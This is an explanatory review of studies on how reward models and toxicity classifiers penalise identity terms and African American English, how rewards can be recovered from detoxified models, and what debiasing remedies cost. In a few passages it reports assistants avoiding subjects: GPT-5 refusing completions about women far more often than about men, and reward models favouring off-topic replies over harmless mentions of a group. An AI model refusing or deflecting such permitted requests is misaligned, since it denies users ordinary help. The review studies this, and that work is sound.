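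Two reward models from the same developer each gave an identity term one of their lowest scores. The smaller model, built on Gemma, gave its highest score, 4.6, to "LOVE". It scored "blacks" at −9.25, among its 22 lowest tokens, along with slurs and words for murder and rape. The other model, built on Llama, gave its highest score to "freedom" and scored "homosexuals" at −11.3, lower than every other token except a fragment of computer code. Both group names scored about 2.8 standard deviations below their model's average token score.

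A low score may only mean that a word is a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. "Pathologist", for example, got the same −9.25 as "blacks". Many readers also find the plural nouns "blacks" and "homosexuals" disparaging in themselves, so some of the penalty may reflect how people use these particular words. The template tests for toxicity scorers avoided such problems by putting every identity term into the same sentence. The nearest equivalent here would be to compare "blacks" with "whites". Neither "whites" nor "heterosexuals" is among the 22 lowest-scoring tokens of the two models, but their absence doesn't show how large the gaps are, and a rare word may be missing only because it isn't a single token.

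Christian and colleagues also searched for the lowest-scoring two- and three-token answers, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to lower the reward. For the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared next to a fragment of code in such answers to both the question about the greatest thing and one about the worst thing. The researchers see this as further evidence of what they call linguistic erasure. A reward model that penalises the word "Jews" in any context would produce this result, but so would one that penalises it as an irrelevant answer to the first question and an antisemitic answer to the second, and a developer would want the second penalty.

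The human data for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose the one they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering roughly 7,500 topics. The reward models scored the same topics as answers to a slightly different question, "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

| Topic | Rank among people | Average rank among reward models |
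|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

"Black people" dropped by about 6,400 places, into the bottom eighth of the list. This result is stronger than the one-word test because the phrase is neutral and people ranked it highly. Still, the models also disagreed with people about topics unrelated to any group, such as electronics. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.29 between people and reward models and 0.55 between pairs of reward models. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, which the reward models did not. The same two ranks for "White people" would show how much of the drop is specific to Black people.

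### Harmlessness data or the base model

Christian and colleagues think the low scores probably come from preference data in which group names appear mostly in rejected replies. They compare this to the false positives of hate-speech detectors. They present harmlessness training only as a possible cause, and this caution is justified because developers document their preference data poorly and each reward model combines several aims in one score. The researchers also did not train the same reward model with and without harmlessness data, which would have tested the explanation directly.

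Comparing the two models from the same developer doesn't settle the matter either. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens are mostly violent or abusive, as expected from harmlessness data. The Llama-based model's are mostly code fragments, which the researchers take as a sign of training for helpfulness. Yet the Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" even closer to the bottom than the Gemma-based model ranked "blacks". It also gave very low scores to "jihadists" and a word for sexual violence, so harmlessness data may have influenced both models.

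Word frequency may also contribute. Most of the ten models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative a word is, this tendency remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the "worst thing" question. A rarely used group name could therefore score lower just because it is rare. Annotators never expressed such a preference, so Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from the base model, the language model that the developer builds the reward model from.

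Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how the base model influences a reward model. They had reward models rank words that psychologists associate with "agency" (such as "success" and "skills") or "communion" (such as "love" and "friends") as answers to 27 positive versions of a question, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and 27 negative versions, such as what the worst thing ever is. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did for the positive questions, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for the negative questions. The underlying Llama and Gemma language models differed in the same way even before any training on preferences.

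The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run with 77,000 preference pairs. Most of the gap disappeared in training with about 100,000 pairs from another dataset. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, still differed from both after that much data. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, although their training method is designed to preserve abilities of the base model.

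The low scores of group names might also come from the base model. A base model trained on web text in which abuse often names gay people might pass on that association even if the preference data were balanced. Christian and colleagues did not test identity terms, so this remains a possibility, but their method is well suited to testing it. Researchers could train reward models from two base models, each with and without harmlessness pairs, and compare the ranks of group names in the four results.

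Other evidence suggests that the bias comes from the preference data. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models trained on several open datasets and tested with short added texts that identify a demographic group. The rewards showed racial and gender bias with every model architecture, so the researchers conclude that the bias comes from the datasets. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences in average reward between demographic groups in all eight leading reward models it tested. The differences followed a similar pattern in most of the models, which could come from shared data or similar training methods. Neither finding rules out the base model as a source of bias, because a bias can occur with every base model and still be stronger with some.

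A high benchmark rank does not reliably indicate low bias. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, the better reward models had smaller differences between groups, but *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that benchmark rank did not predict gender or occupational bias. The same models could avoid racial and religious stereotypes while preferring gender and occupational ones, and an average over all categories hid this because the two tendencies cancelled out.

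### Replies in African American English

The most detailed audit of dialect bias is *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, excluding those with computer code. Twelve of the models were ordinary reward models. The other five were language models trained with DPO, for which the researchers calculated a reward from how much that training had changed a reply's probability.

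RewardBench is almost entirely in mainstream English, so Mire and colleagues translated the prompts and replies into AAE automatically. One program applied ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is" in some sentences. A second changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

In the first test, both replies were in the same dialect, and a reward model was correct if it gave the better reply the higher reward. All 17 models were less accurate in African American English (AAE) than in mainstream English, by one to seven percentage points and by four on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model gave a refusal a higher reward than the reply "1234" in mainstream English, but a lower one in AAE.

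A reward model that often picks the wrong reply in AAE conversations gives an assistant worse training guidance there, on both safety and usefulness, but doesn't necessarily teach it to avoid AAE. To test whether the reward discourages the dialect itself, Mire and colleagues compared the rewards for two versions of the same text.

Reward models use very different scales, so the results are given as effect sizes (Cohen's d), which divide the average difference in reward by a standard deviation. Positive numbers in the table mean that mainstream English received higher rewards. The averages weight all 17 models equally.

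| Texts compared | Range of effect sizes | Average | Models that significantly favoured mainstream English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated RewardBench replies | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 | 17 |
| Tweets and other texts with versions by people, no prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 | 6 |
| Translated replies to AAE prompts | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 | 17 |
| Translated replies to mainstream prompts | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 | 17 |

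The last two rows compare the rewards for AAE and mainstream replies after prompts in each dialect. Every model gave mainstream replies a higher reward after both kinds of prompt, and by almost the same margin, so none favoured replies in the user's own dialect. An assistant trained with such a reward would tend to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English. Some AAE speakers might prefer that, but the reward models would favour mainstream replies even for those who did not.

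The preference for mainstream English largely disappears in the texts with human-written versions. Nine of the 17 models significantly favoured AAE, six favoured mainstream English and two had no clear preference. Without the five DPO models, four of which favoured AAE, the average effect is still close to zero, at about 0.02.

Mire and colleagues also used Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model to estimate the share of AAE in each text, then correlated these estimates with rewards. Nine of the 17 models gave lower rewards to more AAE-like texts in the human-written set. But this correlation compares texts about different subjects, so it is weaker evidence than the pairs.

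### How much the machine translation explains

The automatic translations may cause much of the difference between the two sets. Published examples include "respeck" for "respect", "rememba" for "remember" and "divusity" for "diversity". In one refusal, "fulfill that request" became "fulfill no request", which also changes the meaning. An AAE speaker would be unlikely to write "divusity" to an assistant, and a reward model could reasonably give a misspelled reply a lower reward.

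Both programs' developers had AAE speakers check the results. For each grammatical rule, three speakers judged at least 91.4% of the changes acceptable. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the spelling program's versions of social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. Long, formal refusals are probably harder to respell convincingly than posts.

The dialect model also detected little AAE in the translations. Its estimate of the AAE share in the better replies rose only from 0.06 to 0.10 after translation, compared with 0.39 for AAE texts written by people. Earlier tests showed that this model is unreliable outside Twitter, so the low figure may partly reflect RewardBench's subject matter.

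To separate the effect of dialect from that of misspelling, researchers could score replies that have only the grammatical changes, or add the same number of random misspellings to the mainstream replies. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used the second method on language models answering reasoning questions. The models' accuracy fell by 3.09 percentage points when the questions were in AAE, but by at most 1.23 points when the questions contained random character changes or had been translated into another language. This suggests that misspelling may not fully explain the lower accuracy in AAE that Mire and colleagues found. But these models answered questions rather than comparing replies, and the result doesn't explain why reward models prefer mainstream replies.

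Most of the human-written pairs match tweets from Groenwold and colleagues' dataset with mainstream versions written by paid workers, and the reward models scored them as replies to an empty prompt. Reward models are trained on conversations with an assistant, so their scores for isolated tweets may mean little. Mire and colleagues therefore rely more on the translated RewardBench items and call for pairs of conversational replies written by AAE speakers. So far, the evidence is good that reward models penalise the automatic translations but mixed that they penalise AAE as people write it.

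Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAE in the preference data may explain part of the drop in accuracy. They sampled up to 30,000 texts from each public dataset the models' developers had used. The average AAE share, estimated with the same dialect model, was between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for the untranslated RewardBench replies. A reward model trained on these data would have had almost no examples of people choosing between two replies in AAE.

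### When the dialect of the question changes

Elle tested ten other reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent preference for either dialect. The test used 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming, each in both dialects. Only the dialect of the question varied, and the correct answer stayed the same. Eight of the ten models showed a statistically significant preference, but its direction depended on the task.

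| Task | Average reward with mainstream question minus reward with AAE question |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The difference for mathematics was not statistically significant, and the effect sizes for all four tasks were small, at most 0.25. The averages give more weight to models with a wide range of scores, because Elle combined the raw rewards. Among one developer's models, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on plain Llama favoured mainstream questions by 0.41, while one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAE questions by 0.19. The starting model seems to matter for dialect, as it did for the words about agency and communion.

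This study and that of Mire and colleagues vary different parts of the conversation, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a reward model gives the following scores to two versions of a reply.

| Prompt | Mainstream reply | AAE reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| AAE | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Elle's test compares scores within a column, where the mainstream reply earns 1.0 less after an AAE prompt than after a mainstream one. Mire and colleagues' test of replies compares scores within a row, where the AAE reply to an AAE prompt earns 0.3 less than the mainstream reply. Only differences within a row affect which dialect the assistant learns to use, because a penalty shared by every reply to an AAE prompt cancels out in the reward formula.

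The Bradley–Terry model may also explain why the sign varies between tasks. It compares only replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the reward of every reply to one prompt would not change how well a reward model fits the annotators' choices. If a reward model learns only from such pairs, the data do not determine whether replies to the AAE version of a question should get higher or lower rewards. The average reward for each version may then depend on accidental features of the wording.

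Elle also scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, almost identical to the one Christian and colleagues used. Tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens that occurred only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". For AAE, the difference averaged about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence of a preference for AAE, because the words in the two lists have different meanings and "Calculate" is an especially poor answer to the question.

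AAE tokens scored higher on their own, but AAE versions of the programming problems earned lower rewards, so scores for isolated tokens can show the opposite pattern from scores for whole texts. The low scores for "homosexuals" and "blacks" may mean that a reward model penalises replies about gay or Black people, but researchers would have to score full replies to find out.

### Prejudice and avoidance in trained assistants

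Training on human preferences can also leave prejudice against AAE speakers in place. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, asked language models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke, with no mention of race. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that the models associated AAE speakers with stereotypes more negative than any that experiments had recorded among humans about African Americans.

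The preprint also reports that training with human feedback did not reduce this covert prejudice. It could widen the gap between covert and overt stereotypes, because models learned to avoid openly racist output. One possible reason is that annotators can reject an openly racist reply but rarely see a model judge two speakers who differ only in dialect. Barnhart and colleagues, who did train a model against a preference reward, likewise found that its associations with AAE speakers hardly changed.

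Both findings concern how a model judges AAE speakers, not whether it can write AAE. But they are a reason not to treat polite answers about African Americans as proof that preference training has removed racial bias.

Some evidence suggests that reward models can favour replies that avoid a subject. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that the reward models that avoided stereotypes most strongly also preferred irrelevant replies to coherent stereotypical ones. Suppose a prompt mentions a Muslim neighbour, and the reward model scores a remark about the weather above a stereotype about Muslims. An assistant trained with that model could get a higher reward for changing the subject than for repeating the stereotype.

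A developer might well accept a reward model that ranks a reply about the weather above the stereotypical one, since training should discourage stereotypes. To detect suppression, the test would need a third reply that talks about the Muslim neighbour harmlessly. If the reward model ranks the weather reply above that one too, training will discourage harmless conversation about Muslims along with the stereotypes.

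Research on images has come closer to measuring an effect on output. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising images with reward models shifted the demographic make-up of the people shown. The reward models were supposed to measure image quality, but race and gender helped to predict their scores. The researchers argue that the same skew would affect fine-tuning, selecting the best of several images and choosing training data. Their results don't show how large a similar shift would be in text, where an assistant can avoid mentioning a group.

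Wyer and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused to complete openings about women far more often than openings about men, which is a more direct sign of avoidance in text assistants. OpenAI has not released the reward models used to train GPT-5, so outside researchers cannot check whether those models rewarded the refusals more than harmless completions about women.

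## Inferring the reward from a trained model's behaviour

Developers rarely publish the reward used to detoxify a model. An outsider who suspects that the reward penalised identity terms as well as toxicity may have only the model itself to examine. They can then use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for estimating a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

The main obstacle is that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this can happen even with unlimited data. They add that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the behaviour would lead to the same result in practice.

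### Rewards that fit equally well

Some of the ambiguity doesn't matter to an auditor. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A scorer's error therefore cancels out if it is the same for every continuation of a prompt. An auditor cannot tell from the model's behaviour whether the reward penalised all replies to prompts about Muslims equally, but such a penalty would not have changed the model.

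An auditor also cannot tell at what point in a text the reward applied a penalty. A reward could subtract 0.5 as soon as the word "gay" appears or at the end of the text. The total for the text is the same either way, so the optimal policy is the same.

The reward is ambiguous when toxicity and identity terms occur together. Suppose an auditor pairs the base model's continuation of each prompt with the trained model's, and considers three possible rewards. One penalises toxicity, one penalises identity terms, and one penalises both. In every pair below, the trained model's continuation is harmless and names no group. The last three columns show which continuation each reward favours.

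| Base model's continuation | Penalise toxicity | Penalise identity terms | Penalise both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, names no group | neither | neither | neither |
| Insult that names gay people | trained | trained | trained |
| Insult that names no group | trained | neither | trained |
| Harmless sentence about gay people | neither | trained | trained |

An auditor cannot tell the three rewards apart using the pairs in the top two rows, however many they collect. An insult that names no group can show that toxicity mattered, but only the harmless sentence about gay people can distinguish a reward that penalises toxicity alone from one that also penalises identity terms.

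A single pair of that kind proves little, because models vary their output at random, so the auditor has to compare how often each model mentions the group. In the earlier example, 4% of the base model's continuations mention a group, all of them harmless, and training at a β of 0.5 lowers the share to about 1.5%. With one continuation from each model for 1,000 prompts, only the base model will mention the group in about 39 pairs, and only the trained model in about 15. The other 946 or so pairs don't help with the comparison. The ratio of the two counts before rounding is 2.7, the factor by which the reward lowered the odds of a mention.

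### Comparing probabilities with the base model's

An auditor who can read off both models' probabilities doesn't need to wait for mentions to turn up. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two replies to the same prompt. The table gives invented figures for three complete replies.

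| Reply | Log probability, base model | Log probability, trained model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My neighbour is tall and loves gardening." | −30.0 | −29.8 | +0.2 |
| "My neighbour is gay and loves gardening." | −32.0 | −36.8 | −4.8 |
| "My neighbour is an idiot." | −25.0 | −32.8 | −7.8 |

The log ratio is 5.0 lower for the "gay" sentence than for the "tall" one. If β was 0.1, the reward for the "gay" sentence was 0.5 lower. An auditor who doesn't know β can still compare penalties. The insult's log ratio is 8.0 lower than the "tall" sentence's, so the harmless "gay" sentence got five eighths of the insult's penalty.

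This test uses the same measurements as the perplexity experiments, because the log ratio is minus the loss gap times the number of tokens. It sums over the whole text, which avoids the weakness that Welbl and colleagues identified. In the earlier example of a filter that accepts 1% of texts about women, the loss gap on those texts was only 0.044 per token. Over 100 tokens, that gives a log ratio of −4.4, compared with +0.2 for other texts. The difference is the logarithm of 0.01, so the test would recover the 1% acceptance rate from a model that had learned the filter's output perfectly.

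The test recovers the reward only if training reached its optimum. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) restates a theorem that any fine-tuned model is the optimal policy for a reward equal to its own log ratio. Such a reward exists even for a model that a developer detoxified without one, by further training on harmless comments. A low log ratio for the "gay" sentence is therefore good evidence that training made the sentence less likely, but weaker evidence about why. Training against insults that name gay people might lower the probability of "gay" everywhere, even if the reward never penalised a harmless mention. Conversely, a dialect penalty may have little effect on the log ratio of African American English (AAE) sentences if the model seldom wrote AAE during training.

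Matched sentences also require the auditor to choose which words to test. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this by running the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web text, finding the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counting which tokens come up most often. In models with deliberately planted biases, this found words related to about a third of those biases. The method looks for tokens that training promoted, so an auditor looking for suppressed tokens would have to search for the largest falls in logits instead.

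Such a search can give too much weight to very rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has the same log ratio as one that rises from 0.5% to 50%. Christian and colleagues met this problem when they treated the difference between Gemma and Llama as a reward, and corrected for it by weighting the log ratios. Such weighting could also hide a fall in the probability of a rare identity term, which is a reason to test matched sentences as well.

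When the probabilities are unavailable, samples from both models can take their place. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a network to pick out the trained model's response from among several base-model responses to the same prompt. In the ideal case, the network's score equals the log ratio up to a constant for each prompt. The recovered rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher. Models trained on them were about as good as the originals, winning between 48% and 52% of the comparisons.

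Beigi and colleagues also break the recovered reward into features and look for spurious ones, which requires examples of responses that earned a high reward for a bad reason, such as excessive length. They treat only features that raise the reward on those examples as possibly spurious and regard features that lower it as legitimate. A penalty on identity terms lowers the reward, so their rule would not flag it.

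### Rewards recovered from detoxified models

Two studies led by researchers at Imperial College London recovered rewards from models detoxified by reinforcement learning. Neither reports a test of identity terms or dialect.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) detoxified two Pythia models, small open research models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by training a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model to score harmless text above toxic text. They used 1,500 labeled Jigsaw comments for training and 500 for testing, half of them toxic.

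The main text gives accuracies of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The appendix breaks down the results on the test comments.

| Recovered reward | Toxic comments identified | Harmless comments passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410 million parameters | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |

The averages are lower than the accuracies in the main text. The larger model's recovered reward flagged 26% of the harmless comments, and Joselowitz and colleagues do not report how many of these mention a minority group.

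That recovered reward agreed with the true one on only 72.0% of the test comments. On 14.6% of them, it was right and the true reward was wrong. An auditor needs the recovered reward to reproduce those mistakes, although a developer looking for a better classifier would welcome the corrections. The training data may explain the disagreement. Joselowitz and colleagues seem to have used labeled comments in place of the models' output, with toxic comments representing the model before detoxification and harmless ones representing it afterward. A reward fitted to such comments can reflect the human labels without revealing much about the reward that trained the model.

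They also edited individual comments, including one that told an editor to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ended with "you prick". Removing the insult raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13 and the larger model's recovered reward from −8.74 to −2.27. The recovered reward was still negative, although only a plain request remained. Replacing an identity term in a harmless comment would have tested directly for identity-term bias.

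*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real audit because it used text that the models had written. Base and detoxified versions of each model, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, continued the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for about 20 tokens. A toxicity classifier built on the RoBERTa language model supplied the true reward.

They estimated a probability distribution over many linear rewards rather than a single reward. They started with every feature's weight centred on zero and updated the distribution in five rounds, each with new pairs. The average recovered reward was higher for the detoxified continuation in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and in 77% for one with 8 billion.

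Accuracy is a poor measure of the remaining ambiguity. For the smaller Llama, a reward model fitted in one round was right in 76% of pairs, slightly more often than the one fitted in five rounds. But the five-round distribution was far narrower, which Bou and colleagues interpret as a large reduction in non-identifiability.

However, a narrow distribution can be misleading. Suppose one feature marks toxicity, another marks a group's name, and the two always occur together in the data. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. Because both weights start at zero, the estimate splits the penalty equally between them, so a reward that penalised only toxicity would appear to penalise the group's name as well.

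The method should at least report high uncertainty about the split, but Bou and colleagues use an approximation that treats the weights as independent. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data fix their sum to within a variance of about 0.01, each weight should keep a variance of about 0.50, whereas the approximation gives 0.01. More pairs of the same kind would shrink the approximation's variance further without separating the two explanations. The real features are a language model's internal numbers, which are less neat than these markers but can be correlated in the same way.

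Bou and colleagues also tested for shortcuts by inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts. The uncertainty of the recovered reward separated the resulting texts from normal ones with an AUC of about 0.87, compared with about 0.57 for a toxicity classifier's score. This uncertainty had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, so the test mainly detects unfamiliar text. It might not flag words such as "gay" and "Muslim", which are common in toxicity data.

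*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to reduce ambiguity by giving more weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or with low confidence. A reward that penalises only toxicity would score a harmless mention of an identity term the same as any other harmless text, so the method should give more weight to such pairs if the data contain them.

### Accuracy and reuse

A recovered reward can be highly accurate in telling toxic from harmless text and still flag every harmless mention of a group as toxic. Suppose 1,000 test texts, half of them toxic, include 40 harmless mentions of a group. A reward that flags all 40 and makes no other mistakes is 96% accurate. If its accuracy is 88%, it makes 120 mistakes, and the total doesn't show whether those 40 are among them. An auditor would have to report the false positive rate on harmless mentions separately, as audits of toxicity scorers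 do.

Both teams also used their recovered rewards to detoxify the original models again. Joselowitz and colleagues measured the share of output on RealToxicityPrompts that was toxic. The last column shows a reward recovered from a model that the first attempt had largely failed to detoxify.

| Model | Before detoxification | True reward | Recovered reward | Recovered after failed detoxification |
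|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model's result is less informative, because even the true reward barely reduced its toxicity.

In the experiment by Bou and colleagues, training on the reward from the first of the five rounds produced evasive fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from the second round on produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. But one published example suggests that a model can stay fluent and still stop addressing the prompt's subject. Given a prompt complaining about white writers who profit from "our pain", the model wrote about slavery partway through training on the second-round reward. By the end of training, it wrote about no longer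 reading fiction and did not mention race. Bou and colleagues did not count such changes.

If a recovered reward has the same bias as the original, training on it would pass the suppression on to the next model. A recovered reward could also introduce suppression that the original model did not have. Suppose the true reward subtracts 1 for toxic text and nothing for a harmless mention of a group, while the recovered reward subtracts 0.5 for toxicity and 0.5 for naming a group. Both rewards give the same score to every insult that names a group. At a β of 0.1, however, the recovered reward would cut harmless mentions from 4% of continuations to about 0.03%, while the true reward would not reduce them.

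Skalse and colleagues prove that even if a recovered reward fits perfectly in the setting where researchers inferred it, its values can be almost arbitrary wherever a new setting works differently. Their theorem concerns environments in which the same action can have different outcomes, so it doesn't carry over directly to text, but the practical risk is similar. A reward recovered from continuations of toxic prompts may never have been used to score an ordinary sentence about a gay neighbour, and a developer who reuses it on everyday prompts will be relying on scores that the original data did not determine.

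## Tests of remedies, and what should count as a remedy

An auditor who recovers a biased reward from a trained model finds the problem only after training. To prevent it, a developer can correct the toxicity scorer or the reward model, or judge the finished model by more than its toxicity. Researchers have mostly tested such corrections on the scorer or reward model, without using the corrected version to detoxify a language model.

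### Automated debiasing of a toxicity classifier

Dixon and colleagues reduced bias by adding harmless training examples, which a developer first has to find. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested methods that need no new data. They trained classifiers on 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets from the Founta corpus.

A method called learned-mixin trains two models together. The first uses only the features that might cause bias, such as a tweet's swearwords or its estimated dialect, and the second uses the whole tweet. Since the first model already captures what those features predict, the second has less need to rely on them. After training, the researchers discard the first model.

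The other methods keep only a third of the training tweets. AFLite removes tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, because a model may label those using a shortcut. DataMaps sorts tweets by how confidently a model predicts their labels during training, so a developer can keep only the hardest.

The last three columns of the table use 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Nobody had labeled these for toxicity, so the gap shows bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

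| Classifier | F1, all test tweets | False positive rate, AAE tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Learned-mixin on dialect | 92.3 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 92.2 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Hardest third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
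| Relabeled AAE tweets | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Two debiasing methods, learned-mixin and AFLite, hardly changed the false positive rate on tweets in African American English (AAE). Training on only the hardest third of the examples lowered that rate by three percentage points, but Black authors' tweets became more likely to be flagged as toxic relative to white authors' tweets.

The results for individual words were also mixed. Versions of learned-mixin aimed at suspicious words cut the false positive rate for tweets with swearwords from 65% to about 44%, but lowered overall accuracy from 94% to about 90%. They raised the false positive rate for tweets with identity terms from 10% to between 11% and 14%, whereas training on only the hardest third of the data lowered it to 6% with no loss of accuracy. There is almost no evidence on reclaimed slurs. Judging by the percentages,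 annotators seem to have marked only 14 of the 553 test tweets with slurs or similar terms as harmless.

Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels (last row of the table). They assumed that an AAE tweet and its mainstream English equivalent deserve the same label. They used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate AAE tweets that annotators had marked as toxic into mainstream English. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

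Relabeling produced the lowest false positive rate on AAE tweets, which is consistent with wrong labels causing part of the bias. The evidence from authors' race is weaker, because discarding two thirds of the data at random lowered the ratio almost as much. Translation can also remove an insult along with the dialect, and the results include no separate figure for missed abuse in AAE. Zhou and colleagues advise against using GPT-3 for translation in practice and recommend translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers.

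### Equal scores for different identity terms

Another approach trains a scorer to give the same score when one identity term replaces another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, started with a network that scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. During training they replaced the identity terms in each comment $x$ with others to get a second version, $x'$, and minimised

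$$\sum_x J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_x \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|g(x) - g(x')\big|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary training loss for the score $f(x)$ and the label $y$, and $g(x)$ is the logit, the logarithm of the odds that the comment is toxic. The logits of 0.98 and 0.02 are 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8λ to the loss.

With λ at 5, the average change in score after a swap fell from 0.140 to 0.002 on harmless comments, and both example sentences scored 0.14. The AUC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96. But the drop to 0.002 covers only the 35 terms used in training. For 12 other identity terms, the average change fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so the method mainly protects terms the developer lists.

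Equal scores can still be high. When Garg and colleagues replaced every listed term with the same placeholder, both example sentences scored 0.61. Using that scorer as a reward would not favor straight people over gay people as a subject, but it would discourage a language model from mentioning either.

Sometimes a comment's toxicity score should change when one identity term replaces another. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", and a stereotype that is abusive about one group may be meaningless about another. Garg and colleagues therefore tried applying the penalty on score differences only to harmless comments, where they expected fewer such cases. The average change in toxic comments' scores still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned to represent the identity terms almost alike.

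Swap training also made the scorer miss more abuse. With λ at 5, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original scorer had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that the choice of group mattered in 27 of the 83. The other 56 suggest that the scorer also became more lenient towards abuse that could just as well have named another group.

### False positives and missed abuse

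A scorer that becomes lenient on identity terms can let through more abuse of the groups it was supposed to protect. Suppose 280 of 1,000 comments about gay people are toxic, the same share as in Civil Comments. The table gives invented results for one scorer at four cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Harmless comments flagged (of 720) | Toxic comments missed (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 360 (50%) | 14 (5%) |
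| 0.5 | 180 (25%) | 42 (15%) |
| 0.7 | 72 (10%) | 98 (35%) |
| 0.9 | 18 (2.5%) | 182 (65%) |

If a developer keeps the cut-off at 0.5 but lowers the score of every comment about gay people by 0.2, the results are those in the row for 0.7. The scorer flags 108 fewer harmless comments and misses 56 more toxic ones. It is no better at telling the two apart, and its subgroup AUC, which compares toxic and harmless comments about the same group, stays the same. A better remedy would reduce one error without increasing the other.

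Lowering scores has a similar drawback when the score is used as a reward. In the earlier example, harmless mentions of a group scored 0.60 and other harmless text scored 0.10. Subtracting 0.5 from the score of all text that names the group would erase this difference, so training would no longer make the harmless mentions rarer relative to other harmless text. But an insult naming the group would score 0.45 instead of 0.95. At a β of 0.1, training would cut such insults to about 3% of their original frequency relative to other harmless text, instead of 0.02%. The model would write about 150 times as many of them as under the uncorrected reward.

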